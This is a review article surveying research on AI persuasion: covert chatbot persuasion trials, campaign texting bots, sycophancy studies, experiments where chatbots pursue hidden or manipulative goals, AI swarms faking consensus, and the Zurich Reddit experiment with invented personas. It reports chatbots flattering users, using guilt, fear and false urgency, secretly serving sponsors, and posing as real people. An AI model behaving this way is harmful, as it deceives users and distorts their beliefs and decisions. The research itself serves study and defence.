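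Another is the delay before the final survey. Some participants had last read a remark about basic income weeks earlier, while those in the overt group answered immediately. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who, within 24 hours of the survey, had a conversation that could have led to the subject, and 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. These people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the effect was fading.

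The tenfold gap probably also overstates the lasting advantage of an overt conversation. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was very small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect remained. If it faded to about 40% of its original size within a month, as in the British experiments of 2025, it would be about 0.14, around four times the covert effect.

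An earlier side experiment on the same service suggests that participants did respond to a chatbot with hidden instructions. For about a week in July, the researchers instructed the chatbot either to present social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and they paid participants to discuss the subject. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

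So a hidden instruction can work if someone directs people to the subject. But the social media instruction was also more forceful. It told the chatbot to use the strongest evidence of benefits and not to volunteer any harms, and it didn't set a one- or two-sentence limit. The side experiment doesn't show how much of its larger effect came from arguing harder rather than from directing people to the subject.

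### How far the result reaches

The experiment covered one issue that few people cared about, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Openings to persuade would also be rarer on polarised issues, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Paying people to chat and suggesting economic topics probably produced more openings than ordinary use would. But the participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

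A determined company could also do more than the researchers did, such as raising a subject more often, training the model to be persuasive or steering its web searches towards favourable sources. It could continue for years, whereas this experiment lasted eight weeks.

More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice, and some participants noticed even this restrained version. Those who used it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, so the commercial penalty appeared mostly in their stated intentions. Outside auditors might be a better safeguard, because a chatbot persuades through text that other people can read. Auditors could put the same questions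 to it repeatedly and look for changes in its answers.

### The cost of persuading one voter

Campaigns don't own a chatbot that voters already use, so they have to pay to bring voters to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents.

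In one of their survey experiments, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later. If each conversation costs $3.68 and gains 0.05 of a lasting supporter, each lasting supporter costs about $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, lowered it to $48. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the published paper's range as $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

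The traditional method in this comparison was an unskippable YouTube advertisement, and the result depends heavily on how much of each method's effect in a survey is assumed to remain in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this for advertisements. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. With the median answer, an advertisement would shift support by 0.7 percentage points, and at the researchers' price of $50 per thousand views, each persuaded voter would cost about $7. Newer models may be more persuasive than those tested, which would lower the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter, but probably not to $7.

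Chatbot campaigns are also hard to expand. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States. If each conversation had an effect of 5 percentage points, talking to all of them would gain 5,500 votes spread across the whole country.

### Campaign texting in the 2026 midterms

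In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns tried to start text conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first text and an AI system takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the firms selling such systems, said its system answers within 30 seconds in any language. According to Deseret News (2026), the firm bases each chatbot on a candidate's website, past remarks and preferred talking points.

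CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used an AI texting system despite being "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, so a campaign may find them useful even if they change no one's mind.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI-assisted texts to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Only about 0.9% of them, just over 10,000 people, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a midterm campaign with a response rate of 1.7%. Vector Political, a vendor, told NPR that 5% to 10% of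 people reply, but also that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted the same people several times.

People who reply may be unusually interested. Vector Political said that 10% to 20% of them exchange ten or more texts, and that some people talk to its system for hours.

These figures don't show whether the conversations changed any votes or contributed to Taylor's easy win, because they don't compare the voters with similar people who received no texts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's effectiveness among the open questions after the midterms. Ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

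If 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin each had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the texts would have gained roughly 500 votes, or about 0.05% of the people who received them. Even if a trial could text a random half of the 1.1 million people and record every vote, its margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, four times that effect. Campaigns could learn more by comparing two groups of people who had already replied, one given the chatbot and the other a plain answer.

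California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is dealing with a virtual assistant. Disclosure may not make the conversation itself less persuasive. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot had the same effect whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI. But disclosure does let people decide not to reply.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

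Simon argues that getting people's attention is now harder than persuading them. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments have volunteered to read long messages and may not hold their opinions strongly, whereas a canvasser has to keep a stranger from closing the door. The reply rates in Wisconsin and elsewhere support this argument. The eight-week experiment supports it only partly, since most of the loss occurred among people the message had reached. People have to keep paying attention through a real argument, and a couple of sentences about basic income in a conversation about something else did not hold their attention for long.

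Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots because advertisements made with AI aren't conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point polling error would hide an effect of a tenth of a point.

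Small effects could still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If a third of voters used one company's chatbot and it covertly moved their votes by 1 percentage point, the overall shift would be about 0.3 points, which is larger than the margin in some races. However, the 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, and it is for opinions on basic income, which should move more easily than votes for a candidate. Chatbot companies are a greater concern here than campaigns, because rival campaigns can buy the same texting service and partly cancel each other out, while a company's users would get the covert message from one side only.

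Campaigns might also get around the bottleneck by talking to the same people repeatedly. Anyone who receives a text from Convos can reply at any time until the end of the campaign, and each further conversation costs the campaign very little. But this only works with people who are already willing to talk. In the Meta trial, running the model accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68, and the rest was spent on finding someone to talk to.

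It is also unclear whether repeated persuasion has much more effect. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views changed no more than the lowest third's. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up over time. However, an average of fewer than two conversations is a weak test of daily repetition.

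Future systems might have more ways to reach people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI systems pursuing their own goals could influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person, leaving the person with little information that the AI had not shaped. An AI with this reach would not need to win the person's attention for any single conversation, but no experiment has tested anything like this.

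For now, the easiest way past the bottleneck is for people to start the conversation themselves. Voters already ask chatbots for election advice (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Depending on the survey, between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*).

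Such conversations look much rarer in usage data. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because someone who has 200 conversations in a year and asks about the election in one of them has used AI for election information, although that conversation is only 0.5% of their total. A single conversation that the voter chose to have and paid attention to also resembles the survey experiments more closely than a covert remark does.

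People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than most, and engaged people tend to be harder to persuade. Campaigns still have a reason to influence what chatbots tell them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips. A campaign that does this well reaches voters without paying for their attention, and those voters may never know it influenced the answer.

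## Influence that bypasses a person's judgement

People ask chatbots about quarrels, health worries and money decisions as well as politics. A chatbot can influence them without giving reasons, for example by flattering them, making them feel guilty, inventing a deadline or quietly serving whoever pays for the service. It may do this because of how its developer trained it, because a company wants to keep people talking, or because of instructions from an operator, a business that builds its own product on a developer's model.

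### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant. It comes largely from training on user approval. People tend to reward replies that take their side, so the chatbot learns to do this more often, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering.

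In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

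The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, and the effect on willingness to repair was two to three times as large. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

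These experiments had no neutral group, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. They also measured only intentions straight after the conversation, not whether participants later made up with anyone.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Training on such ratings will therefore tend to make a model more sycophantic, and a developer that removes the sycophancy may lose users to a competitor.

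Agreeing with someone is not always manipulative, since a person who behaved well and is told so has learned something true. Agreement becomes a problem when the chatbot would have approved whichever side of the quarrel the user was on, because its approval is then no evidence of who was right. Users rarely notice this, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Sycophancy fits the account of manipulation as careless influence particularly well, because training on approval rewards replies that please users, whether or not those replies give them good reasons. On accounts that require an intention to manipulate, sycophancy would be a harmful defect but not manipulation.

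### How often this happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read them. It searched for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, ones in which the user handed over moral judgements to the chatbot, and ones in which the user handed over personal decisions or actions.

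Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three patterns, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

These figures cover conversations that could do harm, whether or not they did. The researchers separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written for them. They found signs of a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of a regretted or inauthentic action in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent AI-written messages to a partner or relative and later said things like "it wasn't me".

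The true number could be higher, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice probably don't go back and tell it. But some of the cases may be mistakes, because a model given only one side of a quarrel cannot determine whether the user's partner really is manipulative, and so cannot always determine whether the user's belief is false.

Where there was a risk of false beliefs, the chatbot had most often confirmed what the user already believed and had seldom made something up. In the worst cases, it confirmed elaborate theories that the user was under surveillance. Users tended to ask whether they were right, accept the answer and build on it. Many also asked for a ready-made message or a verdict on someone's character. "Manipulation" describes these conversations poorly, since the users chose to let the chatbot decide, but their autonomy can still suffer if they act on values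 that aren't their own.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which matches what Cheng and colleagues found in the laboratory. Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, because the models had changed and the kinds of people who submit feedback may have changed too.

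### Emotional pressure, false urgency and false authority

A chatbot can also pressure the user. Companies that make companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, have a motive to do this, since they usually earn more from people who stay longer and keep their subscriptions. If a company trains or instructs its chatbot to prolong conversations, the chatbot may respond to "goodnight" by saying how lonely it will be. This is a guilt trip, and assuming the software has no feelings to hurt, the guilt is undeserved. It therefore counts as manipulation under the account of manipulation as inducing a faulty mental state, even if the user sees what the app is doing.

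In the Claude conversations, emotional attachment to the chatbot and treating it as an authority had the strongest links with signs of actual harm. A person in crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to make a decision they regret, so the link doesn't prove that attachment causes harm. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis.

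Appeals to urgency and authority are harder to judge from the words alone. "The offer ends tonight" is a relevant fact unless the chatbot made up the deadline, in which case it is manipulation. Citing a medical guideline gives a patient a reason to believe something, but a system that claims expertise it lacks misrepresents the evidence. An operator can ask for either tactic with one line of instructions.

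*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral replies with four such tactics: authority, emotional urgency, social proof (saying that most people agree) and appeals to altruism. Each participant completed 12 tasks. On the researchers' index of vulnerability, which runs from 0 to 1, authority scored 0.58, urgency 0.53, social proof 0.49, altruism 0.46 and neutral replies 0.22.

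The ranking is only suggestive. The study had just 120 participants, recruited through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. The index also adds together compliance, emotional reaction and loss of trust, so a message that upset people and made them distrust the chatbot could score highly without changing any decision.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

Many tests measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, but not how well those tactics work. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models, with GPT-4o playing the human user and judging the replies. A test like this can show that a model tries to manipulate, but not that it would succeed with a real person.

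In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind measured both with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then read one-sided information cards, while others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of the chatbot conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, they told it not to deceive or invent anything. The eight tactics were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or maligning an outside group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

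In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. When an LLM played the participants, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, which suggests that benchmarks with simulated users can exaggerate how often a model manipulates people.

The effect on participants was more complicated. The table shows what share of the people who initially opposed the promoted side switched to it.

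| Subject | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot beat the cards, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. On health, the manipulative version beat both the other version and the cards. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each of the three subjects. The instruction made the chatbot significantly more effective in three of those 12 comparisons and made no significant difference in the rest, so a chatbot with a goal and no instruction to manipulate often did just as well.

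Some participants also acted on their new views. After talking with the manipulative version about investments, 62% put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Neither version of the chatbot significantly increased donations to a policy campaign.

Individual tactics also had mixed results. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only associations. The chatbot may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

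The tactic counts are also uncertain because they were made by an LLM. It agreed with expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. The results may not apply to other countries, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the US and UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Chatbots with a hidden sponsor

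A chatbot that serves a hidden sponsor may not need obvious tactics to influence users. Suppose an operator has instructed a chatbot to promote high-risk products, and a user asks it whether to start investing. Everything the chatbot says could be true, and the user could still get worse advice than they think they are getting. This is clearly manipulation if manipulation means hidden influence. It is less clear under a definition based on biases and false statements, although presenting sales talk as impartial advice misrepresents what the user is relying on.

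In Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, loneliness and privacy. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on AI, extracting personal data or selling something. In others it had a benevolent hidden aim or none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation. Those who asked about investing, for example, rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

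When the AI had a harmful aim, the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief doubled (odds ratio 2.01). The odds are the number of people who moved divided by the number who didn't, so doubling them would, for example, raise the share who moved from 33% to 50%. This effect is easier to produce here than in the eight-week experiment on basic income, because the user raised the subject and the whole conversation was about it.

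The chatbots with hidden aims were also told to use manipulative tactics, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. An earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues did separate them. According to Shen and colleagues, it found that a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective at steering people towards harmful choices as one combined with explicit psychological strategies. Google's results on policy and finance are consistent with this finding.

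Scanning text may be a poor way to catch manipulation. Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on all their conversations. The scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, whose correlation was only 0.14. Auditors might do better to compare a chatbot's advice with and without the operator's instructions.

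### Advertising and friendship

People often accept influence that doesn't rely on reasons. Perfume advertisements contain no arguments, and friends cheer each other up with praise that isn't entirely deserved. Objecting only when a chatbot does the same may seem inconsistent.

Chatbots operate on a far larger scale than a friend who always takes your side. That makes their influence more important, but it doesn't make it manipulative, just as television isn't manipulative merely because it reaches millions. The friend affects a few people, most of whom have other friends who will disagree. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they measured, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

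Another reply is that chatbots are more intimate than advertisements. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations". A chatbot can learn what someone is ashamed of or afraid of losing, which an advertiser seldom does, and could in principle use it against them. Personal information added little to persuasion in the large British experiments, but those concerned politics, where people reveal less.

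Hidden interests do the most to help influence bypass a person's judgement. Viewers know that an advertiser wants their money and can discount the message, and people usually know roughly what their friends want. A user who believes that a chatbot is neutral has no reason to discount its advice. In one of the experiments on sycophancy, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

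The comparison with friends still partly holds. In the same experiment, participants received identical replies and were told that they came from either a person or an AI. Flattery had the same effect in both cases. A friend who flattered someone this much would presumably do as much damage in one conversation as a chatbot, but friends seem to do it less often.

### Labels and training for users

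That experiment, with 801 participants, also tested AI disclosure. When people thought an AI had written the reply, they trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their judgement of the conflict just as much. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, review earlier work and conclude that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reliably reduce their influence. Disclosure made no difference in the American policy experiments either.

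When a chatbot has a hidden sponsor, AI labels also leave out the most useful information, which is who benefits from the advice. A notice that the chatbot earns a commission might make people more careful, but the experiments on AI labels don't test that.

Some early evidence suggests that training can help people resist this kind of influence. Fan and colleagues built a tutorial in which people play the part of an LLM by predicting the next word, imitating model answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. In doing so, they see how training can produce biased or manipulative text. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third recommended hotels while favouring those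 marked "Featured".

The tutorial reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42% (odds ratio 0.58). If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Participants were also tested straight after the tutorial, when they would remember it best.

It is also unclear whether the tutorial improved people's judgement or just made them refuse more often. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a real charity. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that was trying to get their money ($43.18 against $60.82). This could suggest better judgement, but the averages come from small groups of people who had already decided to pay. In the hotel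 scenario, trained participants rated the chatbot as more ethical than untrained ones did, although it was steering them towards particular hotels.

### The EU ban and company policies

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques meet further conditions. They must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

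A chatbot that secretly steers pensioners into ruinous investments would probably meet these conditions, but ordinary sycophancy probably would not, because the developer did not set out to manipulate anyone and a missed apology is rarely a significant harm in law. The harm condition also makes it hard to test in advance whether a system would break the ban. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, so experiments have to use small stakes such as a bonus payment. They add that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which a rule focused on significant harm could miss.

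AI companies disagree about whether manipulation is among the most serious risks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for. It published early results from the experiments above when it released Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its equivalent policy, leaving it to be covered by its usage rules and its published guidelines for how models should behave.

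Google's approach produces better evidence, but it targets severe, large-scale harm, and its tests have not covered companionship or romance, where emotional pressure is most likely. Flattery needs a different remedy, because its main cause is what developers reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies for use in training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the reply more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

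## Coordinated AI accounts and false consensus

If one operator uses AI to run two hundred accounts that seem to belong to different people, readers may think two hundred people hold the same opinion. This false appearance of widespread agreement is called synthetic consensus. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents will make such consensus cheaper to produce and harder to detect. The article, a policy paper in *Science*, reports no new experiment.

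### How one operator could run many personas

Schroeder and colleagues call a coordinated group of such agents a malicious AI swarm. The operator gives each agent a lasting identity and a memory of what it has said, so it can stay in character for months. The operator also uses software to map who talks to whom online, and places the agents in separate communities, such as a parents' group, a football forum and a local news page. Each agent picks up its community's slang and posts at irregular times.

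When the operator wants to spread a view, the agents express it differently in each place and like one another's posts. They repeat the versions that get favorable replies and drop the others. A central program occasionally updates their shared aim, but no person has to write or schedule the posts.

Earlier operations relied on paid staff or on bots that posted nearly identical text, which made them expensive or easy to spot. Each ability that coordinated AI accounts would use exists in some form, but Schroeder and colleagues give no example of an operation that has combined them all.

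### Why people count voices

Treating agreement as evidence is usually sensible. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who looks into it has a 60% chance of getting it right. One person's endorsement then raises the probability that the claim is true to 60%. If ten people look into it separately and all endorse it, the probability is about 98%, because ten people would rarely make the same mistake independently. But if the ten endorsements come from accounts run by one operator, who would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, they provide no evidence and the probability is still 50%.

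The messages can be very mild. Suppose an account says it has started to have doubts about a policy, and such a remark is 10% more likely if the policy is bad than if it is good. One remark should move an undecided reader from 50% to about 52% confidence that the policy is bad. Fifty independent remarks would justify 99% confidence. A moderator who checked the fifty posts one at a time would find nothing to remove, because the only false thing about them is that they seem to come from fifty people.

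Fake agreement also makes real agreement less convincing. In the example with ten endorsements, a reader who sees a 1% chance that one operator runs all ten accounts should be 61% confident, not 98%. Complete agreement itself becomes a reason for suspicion, because ten independent people seldom agree completely, while one operator can always make ten accounts agree. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome exposure because it teaches people to distrust one another. People could also dismiss real opponents as bots.

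People don't do this arithmetic while scrolling, and they may conform for other reasons, such as wanting to fit in. But the example shows why a swarm could damage collective reasoning even if its posts contain no lies about the subject.

Schroeder and colleagues combine experimental findings with forecasts. Experiments show that LLMs can change minds in a single conversation and write falsehoods that readers find human-like. Research on group judgement supports the claim that crowds need independent opinions to be accurate. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that swarms will stay hidden for long periods, that enough people will see their posts, and that the apparent consensus will change beliefs or votes. They present these harms as conditional, and more likely on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity. They add that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller groups or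 relying more on established news outlets.

### Tipping points in groups of language models

Part of the forecast is that a small, persistent group can overturn what a community takes for granted. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this on groups made up entirely of LLM agents.

In each round, the researchers paired agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. The researchers showed each agent its own last five rounds but did not tell it that it belonged to a larger group. In groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from, all the agents settled on the same letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

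The groups developed preferences that their members lacked, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed them. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose them about equally often. Yet all 40 groups running on Meta's Llama 3 settled on M, as did 26 of 40 groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

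| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. All these thresholds are rough because they come from ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama 3.

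A simplified rule shows why there is a threshold. Suppose 5 of the 24 agents are committed to a new letter, and every ordinary agent copies whichever letter most of its last five partners used. About 22% of an ordinary agent's partners are then committed, so there is a 7% chance that at least three of its last five were, which makes it switch. These switches raise the share of partners using the new letter to about 27% and the chance of switching to 13%, and the process continues until everyone has switched. With only 3 committed agents, it stalls when about 16% of partners use the new letter.

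Critics have objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the models took it for a two-player game. Models reproducing a known outcome would also have had no reason to abandon an established letter because a few agents kept using another. This is a good answer, but it doesn't make the results more informative about people.

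The general pattern also seems to hold for people. In a similar laboratory game with humans, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the group's choice. The threshold is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models, and estimates from real social changes range from 0.3% to 40%. Andrea Baronchelli is an author of the human study, the LLM study and the *Science* article, so the three are not fully independent sources.

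The exact thresholds don't carry over because they vary too much between models, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that the critical number also depends on how group members meet. The paper also cautions that LLM agents behave inconsistently in social simulations.

Political opinions also differ from letters in a game, where players earn points for matching and have no reason to prefer Q to M. Voters gain little by agreeing with a stranger about taxes and may have strong reasons not to. The result is more relevant to customs that people follow because others do, such as what a community considers acceptable to say. Small communities would be the easiest to tip, because a quarter of a 20-person discussion is only five people, while a quarter of a forum with 3.8 million members is 950,000 accounts.

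### The secret experiment on Reddit

The best-known test of hidden AI accounts among real people took place on Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there under invented identities, without the users' consent.

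Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, LLMs wrote 16 possible replies, another LLM picked the best, and the system posted it after a random delay. Some replies used only the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which an LLM had guessed from their earlier comments. A third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas.

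The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, the ordinary ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for people's comments. Personalisation made almost no difference, as in the large British experiments.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the AI's advantage, because each of its comments was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes hasty replies. The personalised replies still ranked in the 99th percentile when compared with individual users, so the AI was clearly good at winning deltas. But the draft leaves out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. People who delete their posts may be less likely to award deltas, in which case leaving them out would inflate the AI's success rate. A delta is also just a public acknowledgement of a changed view, on a forum where people have asked for counterarguments, and the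 researchers did not check whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

Other researchers can't settle these questions. The Zurich team decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The moderators released the AI's comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or background, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience, which it did not have. The archive doesn't show which model or method produced each comment, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the invented identities made the replies more persuasive.

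The experiment also did not test synthetic consensus. The accounts posted those 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so almost every discussion had only one AI comment. The experiment shows that readers can mistake AI accounts for people, but not what happens when twenty such accounts agree.

The Reddit experiment was a serious ethical failure. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and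 to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it called the risks minimal.

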